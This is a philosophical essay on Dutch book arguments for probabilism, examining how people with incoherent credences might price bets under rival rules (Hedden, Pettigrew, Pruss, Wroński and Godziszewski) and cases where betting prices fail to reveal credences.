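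Hedden's own example also fits the recipe. A person has credence 0.7 in *w*1, 0 in "*w*2 or *w*3", 0.8 in "*w*1 or *w*2" and 0 in *w*3. If she also has credence 0 in *w*2 and 0.7 in "*w*1 or *w*3", additivity fails, since 0.7 and 0 do not sum to 0.8. Yet her quotients for *w*1 and for "*w*1 or *w*2" are both 1, like those of a coherent person who is certain of *w*1. The example is less persuasive than it might be, because she would pay up to a full dollar for a one-dollar bet on something in which her credence is only 0.7, and no price in the heights case is that odd.

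### Negative credences and bad bargains

The multipliers in the recipe can be negative. Wroński and Godziszewski give the example of a person whose credences are −1/3 in *w*1, 2/3 in *w*2 and −1 in *w*3, with −5/3, 4/3 and −1 in their negations. These seemingly senseless credences induce the coherent betting quotients 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. For *w*1, the quotient is −1/3 divided by −2, the sum of the credences in *w*1 and its negation.

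A bookmaker could still exploit this person, whose credence in a tautology is −3. If somebody offers to sell her a guaranteed dollar for $2, the weighted result is −3 × (1 − 2), or +3, so the purchase looks good under the expected-utility rule even though she would lose $1. Her fair price for the guaranteed dollar is still $1, since at that price the result is zero. But when the multiplier is negative, buying looks attractive above the fair price and unattractive below it.

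The theorem is about prices that a person thinks favour neither side, so it does not rule out this kind of loss. Wroński and Godziszewski allow that people with negative credences may be exploitable in some other way, and leave open what happens if a person accepts every bet from which she expects no loss.

People whose multipliers are all positive accept a single bet in exactly the cases in which a coherent person with the same quotients would accept it. None of these bets has a negative expected value by the coherent person's probabilities, so no finite set of them can lose money in every case. Cináed and the woman wondering about the stranger's height both have positive multipliers. The recipe therefore fully protects people against a Dutch book if their multipliers are positive, as they must be for credences between 0 and 1.

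### Incoherent people who remain bookable

Many incoherent people also lose money when they bet by the expected-utility rule. Wroński and Godziszewski give the example of a person with credence 1/3 in each of three cases, 1/2 in the disjunction of any two of them, 1 in the tautology and 0 in the contradiction. Her credences in a single case and its negation add up to 5/6, so her betting quotients are 2/5 for each single case and 3/5 for each pair. A bookmaker can sell her a one-dollar bet on each of the three cases for 40 cents. She pays $1.20, exactly one of the bets returns a dollar, and she loses 20 cents.

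The caption of this example's diagram mistakenly describes the person as "un-Dutch-bookable". She is bookable, as the text states, because her quotients for two of the single cases sum to 4/5, while her quotient for their disjunction is 3/5.

The three bets would have done her no harm if she had priced them by the credence rule. At 1/3 of a dollar each they would have cost exactly $1, and a bookmaker would have needed a bet on one of the pairs to exploit her. Her prices go up because she gives the negation of each case too little credence. Each bet looks fair when she weighs it by her credences in that case and its negation, but no single probability function makes all three fair. The woman in the height example also uses a different total for different bets, but all her bets are fair by the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

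Anyone who satisfies negation coherence but violates the axioms in some other way is bookable. Their induced quotients equal their credences, so the two rules agree and the original theorem applies. Wroński and Godziszewski describe someone with credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three cases and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.399 in their negations. (The diagram has 0.2 in place of one of the 0.8s, which would violate the negation coherence stated in its caption.) The first three credences sum to 1.001, so one-dollar bets on all three cases cost her a tenth of a cent more than she gets back.

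This person can be Dutch-booked even though her credences are almost coherent, while the woman who is more confident that a stranger is over six feet tall than that he is over five cannot. So when people price bets by expected utility, whether they can be Dutch-booked is a poor guide to how incoherent their credences are.

It also follows that if such people satisfy negation coherence, the Dutch book argument still gives them a reason to satisfy the other requirements. A defender of the argument could try to establish negation coherence separately, perhaps by claiming that a credence of 0.4 in no rain is the same thing as a credence of 0.6 in rain. But then nobody could violate negation coherence, and the person with credences of 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation, against whom the argument seemed to work, could not exist. If people can violate it, the defender needs some reason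 other than a Dutch book to think that they shouldn't.

### Why incoherence might still be irrational

Hedden concluded that incoherence may well be irrational, but not because it makes a person exploitable. In some decisions, the expected-utility rule gives an incoherent person incompatible recommendations, depending on how she divides up the possibilities. According to Pettigrew, Hedden blames the credences in such cases, not the rule. Wroński and Godziszewski similarly hold that if an unbookable person is irrational, "we need a different argument to show it". One candidate is an argument from accuracy. Cináed would be closer to the truth with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not it rains.

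The person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 illustrates Hedden's point. A bookmaker can take two cents from her while she follows the credence rule, but not if she changes to the expected-utility rule. Her credences stay the same, so anyone who thinks they were defective before the change should think they still are. Armendt answered the complaint that incoherence can pay with much the same reasoning. If the flaw doesn't depend on which side of the book she takes, it is hard to see why it should depend on whether there is a book at all.

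De Finetti would reject the whole description of the woman wondering about the stranger's height. By his definition, her credence in "over five feet" is 5/6, and 0.45 corresponds to nothing. Wroński and Godziszewski see "little gain" in defining credences by prices, and assume only that a real number can express a credence.

Even without de Finetti's definition, a defender of the betting view can ask what makes the woman's credence 0.45 if she chooses exactly as a coherent person would. Pruss suggested that anyone who uses his way of weighing bets and escapes every Dutch book has a coherent counterpart who would always make the same decisions. He added that, according to Paul Pedersen, the idea goes back to de Finetti. If the woman and her counterpart always made the same choices, it would be tempting to say that they had the same credences and that she reported hers eccentrically.

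They do differ, though not over single bets. The theorem covers only decisions about whether to take a bet at a given price. Pettigrew replies to Hedden that credences like hers can lead a person to prefer an option that is worse than another in every possible case. Her incoherence therefore shows in her choices, as the defender of the betting view said it must, though no Dutch book reveals it.

That verdict depends on the expected-utility rule. Pettigrew also argues that an incoherent person may follow either rule, and so may still accept bets that guarantee her a loss. By contrast, Pruss developed a way of valuing bets that protects a wider class of incoherent people from Dutch books (*Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, 2021).

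## How a person with incoherent credences should value a bet

The credence rule exposes incoherence that the expected-utility rule often hides, so how much betting reveals depends partly on which rule an incoherent person ought to follow. Pettigrew finds both rules intuitive and looks for cases in which they give different results.

### Cases that favour each rule

Suppose a man has credence 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation, and somebody offers him a bet that pays £100 if the claim is true. The credence rule requires him to buy it for £98, risking £98 to gain £2 even though he is equally confident of both answers. The expected-utility rule allows him to pay at most £50, which seems far more sensible.

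Pettigrew suggests why the credence rule might seem right even if it is wrong. The people we meet are often incoherent, but they tend to become less confident of a proposition as they become more confident of its negation. For them, high confidence in a proposition is a good reason to pay a high price for a bet on it. We may have formed our intuitions by thinking about such people, in which case those intuitions are a poor guide to how someone who is nearly certain of both a proposition and its negation should bet.

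Pettigrew's other case favours the credence rule. Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has credence 0.99. Each can buy, for £99, a bet that pays £100 if it rains. The expected-utility rule multiplies the possible £99 loss by 0, so the bet is worth 0.01 × £1, or a penny, to Dima and 99 pence to Esther. Both values are positive, so the rule requires both women to buy the bet, as it would at any price below £100. But Dima could object that she thinks rain is only 1% likely and does not want to risk £99 for an improbable gain of £1. Pettigrew thinks we would accept this as a rational defence. Under the credence rule, she should pay no more than £1 for the bet.

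I would put less weight on Dima's case than on the case of the man with two credences of 0.99. Her defence mentions the risk of losing £99, but she has no confidence at all that she will lose it. When we hear that somebody thinks rain is 1% likely, we naturally assume that she thinks a dry day is 99% likely. If we are assuming this about Dima, Pettigrew's explanation of our mistakes applies here too.

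Hedden's main argument for the expected-utility rule was that betting is one type of behaviour among many. If credences guide the decision to carry an umbrella by weighting its possible outcomes, a theory on which they guide bets differently is more complicated, and he saw no reason for the complication. This is a good argument if the expected-utility rule actually tells an incoherent person what to do.

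### Which possibilities to weigh

To apply that rule, a person first has to divide the possibilities into a *partition*, a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. If her credences are coherent, she gets the same result from every partition that determines what she will win or lose, but if they are incoherent, the result may depend on which of these partitions she uses.

In Pettigrew's example, Cináed, now with different credences, must buy one of two bets for £4. Bet 1 pays £10 if it rains and Bet 2 pays £10 if it does not, so with either bet he gains £6 or loses £4. His credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. He also has credences in four more detailed possibilities: 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, 0.3 in wind without rain, and 0.3 in neither. His credences violate additivity because those in the two rainy possibilities sum to 0.4, while his credence in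 rain is 0.6.

| Partition | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| rain, no rain | 0.6 × £6 − 0.4 × £4 = £2 | 0.4 × £6 − 0.6 × £4 = £0 |
| the four combinations of rain and wind | 0.4 × £6 − 0.6 × £4 = £0 | 0.6 × £6 − 0.4 × £4 = £2 |

The wind affects neither bet. Yet he should choose Bet 1 if he ignores it and Bet 2 if he does not. (The preprint of Pettigrew's paper appears to attach the two verdicts to the wrong partitions.)

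Pettigrew infers that rationality cannot require us to maximise expected utility, and at most permits it, since nobody could satisfy a requirement that makes incompatible demands. Hedden had considered such cases in a footnote, but he kept the requirement and concluded that the credences themselves were irrational. In his example, a person has credence 0.2 in each of three exclusive cases, A, B and C, but credence 0.8 in "B or C". An act worth 3 if A is true and −1 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.2 when she weighs the three cases separately, and −0.2 when she treats "B or C" as a single case. Her credences therefore commit her both to doing it and to not doing it.

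Hedden's answer seems better to me, because a rule that works for every coherent person and fails only for some incoherent ones is not obviously at fault. But he noticed that his answer leaves some incoherent people uncriticised. Someone whose credences are all 0.8 times a coherent person's violates normalization and negation coherence, though changing the partition never changes her decisions.

Wroński and Godziszewski deny that the bettor may choose how to partition the possibilities. A bet on A wins if A is true and loses if it is false, so they hold that only her credences in A and in its negation matter. They say that if someone who resists the axioms insists on weighing every possible case separately, that person "would truly become Stubborn", though they allow that this is debatable.

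Whether a person with incoherent credences can be made to lose money depends on how she weighs the cases. The person in the paper's example has credence 1/3 in each of three cases and 1/2 in each pair. The paper's formula gives a one-dollar bet on each case a weight of 1/3 on winning and 1/2 on losing, which prices it at 40 cents, so she loses money by buying all three. If she weighs the cases separately, the weight on losing is 2/3, and each bet is worth 33⅓ cents. The three bets then cost exactly a dollar, and nobody can make a book against her. The same is true of anyone who always bets this way, provided her credences in the single cases are not negative and not all zero, because she bets like a coherent person whose probabilities are in the same proportions.

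The drawback of this protection is that her credences in disjunctions play no part in her decisions. It is odd to say that somebody has credence 1/2 in "A or B" if that credence never guides anything she does. There is also no natural place to stop dividing the cases. In a reply to a comment on his post *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, Pruss (2019) points out that someone who has worked out the value of a bet on a die may then realise that she does not know whether it will rain tomorrow, which turns her six cases into twelve. Since her credences in the twelve cases need not add up to her credences in the original six, the value she gives the bet can change even though rain is irrelevant to it.

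### Permission to follow either rule

If neither rule is compulsory, perhaps an incoherent person may follow whichever she likes. Pettigrew uses this thought to rebuild the Dutch book argument. The revised argument has three premises:

1. A person may pay any price for a bet up to its stake times her credence in the proposition.
2. The Dutch book theorem holds.
3. Credences are irrational if they *permit* a series of decisions that is certain to leave her worse off than another series open to her.

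The first premise is weaker than the credence rule, which required her to pay, because it also allows her to follow the expected-utility rule. The third premise is stronger than the original, which ruled out only credences that *require* a losing series.

Suppose Cináed has his earlier credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Somebody offers him $65 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, and $22 for one that pays $100 if it does not. He may sell both under the credence rule, in which case he receives $87 and owes $100 whether or not it rains. He may also refuse both under the expected-utility rule. Since he is not forced to take the loss, he would escape criticism under the original third premise, but he does not under the new one.

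Pettigrew expects anyone who accepts the old third premise to accept the new one, because an ideally rational person's credences would neither require nor permit a sure loss. I think the new premise needs more support. If a person must make each of several decisions, she must make them all, but being permitted to make each one doesn't mean she is permitted to make them all. For example, a guest may be free to take either of the last two slices of cake but not both.

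A series of choices can lead to a sure loss without any obvious irrationality, even when each choice is permissible whatever came before. Suppose a woman cannot rank a piano against a painting, and adding £1 to either does not change this. She may swap the painting and £1 for the piano, and later swap the piano for the same painting, which leaves her £1 poorer. If it is reasonable to be unable to rank such different things, attitudes that permit a sure loss are not always irrational. A defender of the premise would then have to explain why credences should be held to a higher standard.

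The first premise is also open to objection. It allows the man with two credences of 0.99 to pay £98 for his bet, and it is hard to see why he should be allowed to. Pettigrew considers none of the objections decisive, but they worry him enough that he looks for an argument that relies on the credence rule as little as possible.

### Bad choices without a book

His second argument, which he calls *bookless*, starts by accepting the expected-utility rule. An option is *dominated* if some alternative is better in every possible case. Buying the bets in a Dutch book is a mistake because it is dominated by refusing them, and a person can also choose dominated options when no Dutch book is involved.

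Pettigrew shows this with Hedden's own unbookable person, who has credence 0.7 in *w*1, 0.8 in "*w*1 or *w*2" and 0 in the negation of each. She has to choose between two options with these utilities:

| | *w*1 | *w*2 | *w*3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

She prefers B even though A is better in every case. The sums for A and B use different partitions, because A has the same utility in *w*2 and *w*3, while B has the same utility in *w*1 and *w*2.

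The woman wondering about a stranger's height makes the same mistake. She has credence 0.45 that he is over five feet tall and 0.09 that he is not, and credence 0.5 that he is over six feet and 0.5 that he is not. She values an option that pays $10 if he is over five feet and $11 if he is not at $5.49, and one that pays $8 if he is over six feet and $9 if he is not at $8.50. She therefore takes the second, even though the first pays more whatever his height.

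Pettigrew proved that the expected-utility rule ranks every dominating option above the option it dominates if and only if the person's credences are additive, equal 0 for contradictions and equal some positive value *M* for tautologies, where *M* need not be 1. Such credences are probabilities multiplied by *M*. Equivalently, they have the same total over every partition.

The proof uses that last description. Suppose a person's credences total *x* over one partition and a larger number, *y*, over another. Option A has a slightly different utility in each part of the first partition, always above the midpoint of *x* and *y* but below *y*. Option B has a slightly different utility in each part of the second, always above *x* but below the midpoint. A is therefore better than B in every case. But the expected utility of A is less than *x* × *y*, since its utilities are all below *y* and the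 credences that weight them total *x*. The expected utility of B is more than *x* × *y*, since its utilities are all above *x* and the credences that weight them total *y*, so she prefers B.

This leaves only the people whose credences are scaled-down probabilities, the same group that Hedden's footnote left uncriticised. To cover them, Pettigrew restores the credence rule, but only when a person has positive credence in a proposition and credence 0 in its negation, and is considering a bet on that proposition. Dima is in this situation. So is someone with credence 0.8 in a tautology and 0 in a contradiction. Under the restricted rule, this second person will sell a bet on the tautology for £80, although it is certain to cost her £100. She cannot reply that by 0.8 she means certainty, because Pettigrew stipulates that 1 represents the highest credence anyone can have. One rule or the other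 therefore leads every incoherent person to a dominated option.

The restricted rule would also expose the person in Hedden's own example to a Dutch book. He has her hold positive credence in *w*1 and in "*w*1 or *w*2", and credence 0 in the negation of each, so the rule applies to both. She will sell a one-dollar bet on *w*1 for 72 cents and buy one on "*w*1 or *w*2" for 78 cents. By the expected-utility rule, she will also sell a one-dollar bet on *w*2 for a cent, since she has credence 0 in losing it. If the bet she bought pays out, she owes a dollar on one of the bets she sold, so she loses five cents in every case. A supporter of Hedden therefore has good reason to resist even this small concession, and the case for the concession rests on the intuition about Dima.

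The larger part of the argument also has a weakness, because a person may weigh each option by its own partition. If Hedden's person weighs both options by *w*1, *w*2 and *w*3, with credences of 0.7, 0 and 0, she gets 54.6 for A and 51.8 for B and chooses correctly. Pruss had described such a procedure, in which a person compares options by the coarsest partition that settles the payoff of every option. When both options are given the same non-negative weights, a dominated option can never be valued above the one that dominates it.

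Pettigrew's figures also depend on where zero is on the utility scale. If we subtract 74 from every entry in the table, A is worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, and B is worth 0, so she prefers A. A utility scale ordinarily has no natural zero, so moving the zero should not change anybody's preferences. When both options are valued using the same partition, preferences stay the same because both totals shift by the same amount.

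A defender of the bookless argument can reply that using a shared partition creates a different problem. When Cináed must choose between the bets on rain and no rain, the coarsest partition ignores the wind, and he chooses Bet 1. Now add a third option, on which he loses £5 if it is windy and £6 if it is still. He would never take it, but to compare all three he has to consider the wind, and then he prefers Bet 2 to Bet 1. Adding an option he rejects has therefore reversed his choice between the other two. Ramsey thought it absurd for choices to depend on how the options are presented, as Cináed's do here. So Cináed's incoherence shows in his choices, even though the more careful procedure stops him from choosing dominated options.

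### Valuing everything one holds together

Pruss avoids both troubles by giving up the weighted sum. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, restates the rule from his 2021 paper. A person lists the possible payoffs of everything she would hold, from the smallest to the largest. She counts the smallest in full, because she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds each step up to the next payoff, multiplied by her credence that she will get more than the lower amount:

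*value = y*1 + (*y*2 − *y*1) × *credence in more than y*1 + (*y*3 − *y*2) × *credence in more than y*2 + …

Pruss's rule gives the ordinary expected value for a coherent person, but can differ greatly from it for an incoherent one. Pruss imagines someone with credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". Everyone agrees that a sure $100 is worth $100 to her. But if the payoff is $99 on heads and $101 on tails, the weighted sum falls to 0.01 × $99 + 0.01 × $101, or $2. (His post gives $1.) By his rule the value is $99 + 0.01 × $2, or $99.02, so a small change in the payoffs makes only a small change in the value.

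Pruss called the rule "harm reduction" for people with inconsistent credences. A commenter asked whether someone who knew her credences were inconsistent would do better to reconcile them. Pruss agreed, but asked what she should do if she didn't know.

The rule works well for a person who has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, provided she has credence 1 that one or the other is true. A one-dollar bet on either is worth 60 cents to her. The two bets together pay a dollar in every case, so the pair is worth a dollar. If she already holds one, the other adds only 40 cents. If a bookmaker offers each bet for 55 cents, she will therefore buy one but not the other.

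In *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism* (Pruss 2019), a person accepts a new bet only if it does not lower the total value of her bets. She starts with no bets, which has a value of 0, so the total never falls below 0. A set of bets that loses money in every case has a negative value, so she can never end up with one, however many bets she is offered.

The protection depends on three conditions, which do not include additivity. Her credence in contradictions must be 0, her credence in tautologies must be 1, and she must never be more confident of a proposition than of another that it entails. Pruss proved that, given the first two conditions, his rule ranks every dominating option above the one it dominates if and only if the third holds.

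Pruss's rule and the expected-utility rule protect different people. A person with credence 1/3 in each of three cases and 1/2 in each pair is bookable by Wroński and Godziszewski's formula, but she satisfies all three of Pruss's conditions. Under his rule, she will pay up to 33 cents for a bet on one case but only about 17 cents more to add a bet on a second, so no bookmaker can sell her the whole set at a profit.

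The woman wondering about the stranger's height is the opposite case. No one can make a Dutch book against her if she follows the expected-utility rule, but she is more confident that he is over six feet than that he is over five, so Pruss's rule does not protect her. By his rule, a bet that pays $1 if the stranger is over six feet is worth 50 cents to her. A bet that pays $1.01 if he is over five feet and one cent if he is not is worth only 46 cents to her, though it always pays more than the first.

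*Do inconsistent credences lead to Dutch Books?* (Pruss 2019) uses an earlier version of the rule, which sums gains and losses separately. Under this version, the person with two credences of 0.6 values the 55-cent purchase at 0.6 × 45 cents − 0.6 × 55 cents, a loss of six cents, and declines even the first bet. The two versions agree for coherent people. For this person, they differ on whether she refuses the first bet or the second, and her credences do not settle which version applies.

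### Two choices in a row

In a blog post, *A problem for Level Set Integrals*, Pruss (2020) presents a difficulty for his own approach. He considers someone with credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". She first chooses between a sure $1 and a ticket that pays $3 on heads. She then chooses between another sure $1 and a ticket that pays $3 on tails of the same toss.

She values each ticket at 75 cents, so she takes the sure dollar both times and ends with $2. The two tickets together would have paid her $3 however the coin landed. Remembering the first choice doesn't help her, because with one dollar in hand, taking the tails ticket would leave her with $1 or $4, which she values at $1.75, while taking a second dollar would leave her with $2.

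She has made a series of decisions that is certain to leave her worse off than another series she could have chosen. This is not a Dutch book, because she has not lost money, but Pettigrew condemns such a series in the third premise of his original argument. In a comment under the post, Pruss added that he thought he could prove that the problem arises whenever additivity fails.

Pruss replies that she is in trouble only if she does not know which offers are coming. If she expects both choices, she can compare the four possible plans and see that the best is to take both tickets. Once she holds the heads ticket, she still has reason to take the tails ticket, because the two tickets together give her a sure $3, while the heads ticket and a dollar are worth $1.75 to her. Pruss compares her to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move. The difficulty arises only if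 she cannot foresee the series of offers and her own choices do not affect it, which he thinks is rather contrived.

The case does not seem so contrived to me. We often make decisions without knowing which others will follow, and a coherent person who values only money can take each one on its own without ever ending up in this position. A commenter made the related point that nobody is likely to use Pruss's rule in practice, since even a coin toss and a die roll together require credences in 4,096 propositions. The rule is interesting because it might remove the reasons for being coherent, and the lost dollar counts against it in that respect.

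But some coherent people lose the dollar too. Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational choice for people who dislike risk, and Pruss describes it as formally very similar to using his rule with inconsistent credences. In her theory, a person may give a chance of doing better less weight than its probability. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in heads and weights each chance by the square of its probability. She gives a 1/2 chance of winning $3 a weight of 1/4, so she values each ticket at 75 cents and ends with the same $2.

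If Buchak is right that such caution is rational, losing the dollar doesn't by itself show that a person's credences are defective. Nobody could tell from any of these choices whether the person had incoherent credences or merely disliked risk.

### Whether acceptable bets make an acceptable package

Pruss's rule protects people from Dutch books because it violates the package principle. The person with two credences of 0.6 would accept either bet on its own at 55 cents, but not both together. If she judged them separately, she would buy both and lose ten cents.

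The familiar objection to the package principle is that one bet can change what another is worth to us, as with Armendt's man who needs a dollar for the bus. Armendt's replies to it do not work against someone who follows Pruss's rule. She values every dollar equally, so measuring payoffs in units of value changes nothing. She also pays twice as much for a bet with twice the stake, $1.20 for a two-dollar bet on the claim, so her betting quotient does not vary with the size of the bet. The pair of bets is worth less to her than the sum of its parts only because the second bet pays out where the first does not, and her credences in those two possibilities total more than 1. She does not have a divided mind in Armendt's sense either, because her rule depends only on the total payoff in each case and so gives two descriptions of the same option the same value.

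Wroński and Godziszewski argue that we cannot simply apply the usual definition of a fair bet, as one with an expected value of zero, to an incoherent person. The natural reason for anyone who values only money to accept the package principle is that expected values add up, as they did in the proof of the converse theorem, so a set of fair bets must itself be fair. But expected values are guaranteed to add up only if the credences are probabilities, and an incoherent person's are not. If the argument held for everybody, no set of fair bets could guarantee a loss, and there would be no Dutch books.

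For someone who prices single bets by the credence rule, the package principle is very close to additivity itself. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, that a one-dollar bet on each is worth her credence in it, and that the pair is worth the same as a one-dollar bet on "A or B". If the pair is also worth the sum of the two separate values, as the package principle requires, her credence in "A or B" is the sum of her credences in A and in B. Anyone who doubts additivity can therefore refuse to accept the principle.

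The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a way of doing without it. He assumes that a person's beliefs place no limits on what she might want. So for any incoherent person, there could be another with the same credences who cares only about the money from the transaction in front of her. If a bookmaker offers her the bets one at a time, she never considers them as a package. She ends up with a sure loss that she could have avoided, though she was trying to get as much money as possible, and Schwarz blames her beliefs.

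Her narrow desires do harm only in combination with incoherent credences, since a coherent person with equally narrow desires would never accept a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. This is a good reason to think that something is wrong with her credences, although a follower of Pruss's rule will want to blame her desires, because she would have refused the second bet if she had cared about the first. The suggestion still needs a rule for pricing a single bet. It works against the person with two credences of 0.6 if she follows Pruss's rule one bet at a time, but not against Cináed, with his credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, if he follows the expected-utility rule, because his prices for single bets are already those of a coherent person.

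## Credences that do not set betting prices

Hedden, Pettigrew and Pruss disagree about how an incoherent person should turn her credences into prices, but all three assume that she has prices and that her credences set them. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. By the credence rule, he would pay £60 for a bet that returns £100 if she is both. He would also sell, for £30, a bet on which he owes £100 if she is an astrophysicist. These two trades leave him £30 down. If Sarah is both, the payouts cancel. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses another £100, and if she is not an astrophysicist, neither bet pays. So he loses at least £30 in every case.

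Now suppose that Joachim's religion forbids gambling, so he turns down every bet. His degrees of belief are as incoherent as before, but he has no betting quotients to check against the probability axioms.

### Refusing to bet

Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books, points out that we cannot deal with such people by assuming that everyone accepts every bet with a non-negative expected value, because not everyone does. Warning Joachim about clever bookmakers would not help either. He may doubt that there are any, and as Hájek points out, the probability axioms should not determine how confident anyone is that such bookmakers exist.

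Joachim's incoherence can still show in other choices. Suppose he has two tickets to the same dinner and wants to give Sarah one that will get her in. One ticket admits any astrophysicist, and the other admits only astrophysicists who are climate activists. If he follows his credences, he gives her the second, although the first would get her in whenever the second would. Ramsey, who measured credences with gambles for prizes of any kind, could have counted this gift as a gamble. So a refusal to bet money defeats the literal betting test, but not the broader idea that incoherence shows in choices.

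### Odds posted for protection

In 1976 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to deal with refusal to bet by considering people who have to bet. The Encyclopedia's entry describes a *forced betting situation*, in which a person must post a betting quotient for each proposition, and an opponent then chooses the size of the stakes and who takes which side. If she values only money, it seems irrational for her to post incoherent quotients. Jackson and Pargetter planned to extend this verdict to people who are free to refuse.

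Kennedy and Chihara (1979) criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Dutch book argument*. According to the Encyclopedia, they argued that even someone forced to bet may have reason to think her incoherent odds are safe, since an opponent might need a very complicated logical truth to exploit them. They also argued, as did Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz in 1980, that it may be rational to have incoherent credences even when it is irrational to post incoherent odds.

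The odds a person posts can differ from her credences. Suppose the person with credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation normally follows the credence rule, but now has to post odds for an opponent who wants to win as much as he can. If she posts her credences, he can set a stake of $1 million on each side and take $20,000 from her for certain. She foresees this and posts 0.5 and 0.5. These odds obey the axioms, so no book is possible, but her credences are still 0.51 and 0.51.

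Someone who follows the expected-utility rule would post the same odds because a one-dollar bet is worth 50 cents to her. This woman still thinks each bet is worth 51 cents, but she posts a lower price because of what her opponent would do with a higher one. She might reveal her incoherence if a stranger offered her a single bet for 50.5 cents and she saw no danger in it. But if she suspects a trap behind every offer, she will always quote coherent prices, so nobody will find her incoherence by betting with her.

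In *Coherence*, Skyrms considers a list of such worries, including Kennedy and Chihara's, and replies that they concern "the dramatic device, rather than that of the underlying logic". This is a good answer to the complaint that incoherent people need not lose money. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use bets to test whether people are coherent, since the test needs the device to work.

### A claim that logic has already settled

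Vineberg also describes people whose credences differ from the prices they think fair. Suppose a student knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, though it violates the axioms if they require credence 1 in every logical truth. But the student knows that 50 cents is not the fair price of a one-dollar bet on the formula, because the bet is worth a dollar if the formula is a logical truth and nothing if it is a logical falsehood.

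If she has to post odds, her best choice may be far from her credence. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that the formula is true. Her opponent has worked out the answer and will take the winning side of a one-dollar bet.

| She posts | Loss if the formula is true | Loss if it is false | Loss weighted by her credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.6 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.48 |
| 1 | $0 | $1 | $0.40 |

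She does best to post 1, as she would with any credence above 0.5, so her opponent can learn from her odds which way she leans but not how strongly. If the formula is true, her posted odds are what the axioms require, even though her credence violates them.

The opponent's only advantage is in logic, and the axioms make no allowance for people who are bad at logic, so calling the advantage unfair is a weak defence of the betting test. A better defence is that the Dutch book argument concerns an ideal of rationality. Hájek says the argument suits logically omniscient agents, who know every logical truth and so would never be in the student's position. Vineberg finds this notion of ideal rationality unclear, and thinks the student's credence meets another ideal, that of reflecting the student's evidence. Whichever ideal matters more, the student's posted odds are a poor guide to what she believes.

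### Bets that nobody can settle

Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a ticket that pays if some hypothesis about distant planets is true. If nobody finds out in his lifetime whether it is true, he cannot cash the ticket even if it is a winner. Someone who is sure that nobody will find out might pay nothing for a bet that such a planet has life, and nothing for a bet that it doesn't. She would do this whether her credences in the two were coherent, such as 0.5 and 0.5, or incoherent, such as 0.9 and 0.9.

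Even when a bet can eventually be settled, its price may differ from the buyer's credence. Darrell Rowbottom pointed out in 2007 that the buyer pays now and collects later, while the seller has the money in the meantime. Suppose a dollar in ten years is worth 60 cents now to a woman who has credence 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. She will buy or sell a one-dollar bet on either, payable in ten years, for 30 cents. A bookmaker can buy both bets from her for 60 cents and collect a dollar in ten years, so she is certain to lose 40 cents. By this test, she would wrongly count as incoherent, at least if we measure losses in dollars and ignore when she pays them.

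A bet can also affect the truth of the proposition it is about. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz gives the example of a bet on the proposition that one will not buy any bets today. A person might have credence 0.95 in this proposition, but she should pay nothing for the bet, because buying it would make her lose. She could also safely pay 99 cents for a one-dollar bet that she *will* buy a bet today, however unlikely she thought this was before the offer. The prices she would pay for the two bets therefore do not depend on her earlier credences.

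Hájek gives a similar case with two bets. A man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, he is less confident about her mood and will pay less for a bet that it is good.

We could restrict the test to propositions for which credences do set betting prices, but Hájek points out that a person might violate the axioms only in her credences about the others. Jeffrey answers that the same laws should apply whatever a hypothesis is about. If bets on sport show that our credences should obey the laws of probability, our credences about planets should obey them too. Schwarz relies on a similar principle, and adds that incoherence tends to spread. If someone's credence in "A or B" is wrong, so are many of her other credences, and it would take some fine-tuning to confine the errors to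 the propositions that the test excludes.

Jeffrey's principle is hard to deny, since consistency should not depend on whether anyone can pay out on a bet. But betting still cannot test every credence the principle covers. A woman with credence 0.9 that there is life on a distant planet and 0.9 that there is none violates the norm of consistency, even if no bet would show it. Bets on related claims may not help reveal her incoherence either. Her credences in "life and rain tomorrow" and "no life and rain tomorrow" may also be too high, but nobody can settle bets on those if it rains.

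### Bets that are real only when they lose

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, look for a case in which someone clearly has credence 0.5 that a fair coin landed heads but should not bet at those odds. They first consider a bookmaker who offers a bet on heads only if the coin has landed tails. Someone offered this bet should refuse it, but her betting odds still match her credence, because the offer shows that the coin landed tails and her credence in heads falls to nearly 0.

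Betting behaviour can fail to reveal incoherence in credences that do not set betting prices. In *Forgery*, the bookmaker offers a bet on heads whichever way the coin has landed. If it landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has replaced both sides' money with forgeries so good that neither side can tell. The offer looks the same in both cases, so the bettor's credence in heads stays at 0.5. But she should refuse the bet at any odds, because she can lose only real money and win only fake money. Someone with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails should refuse it too, so her choice would not distinguish her from a coherent person.

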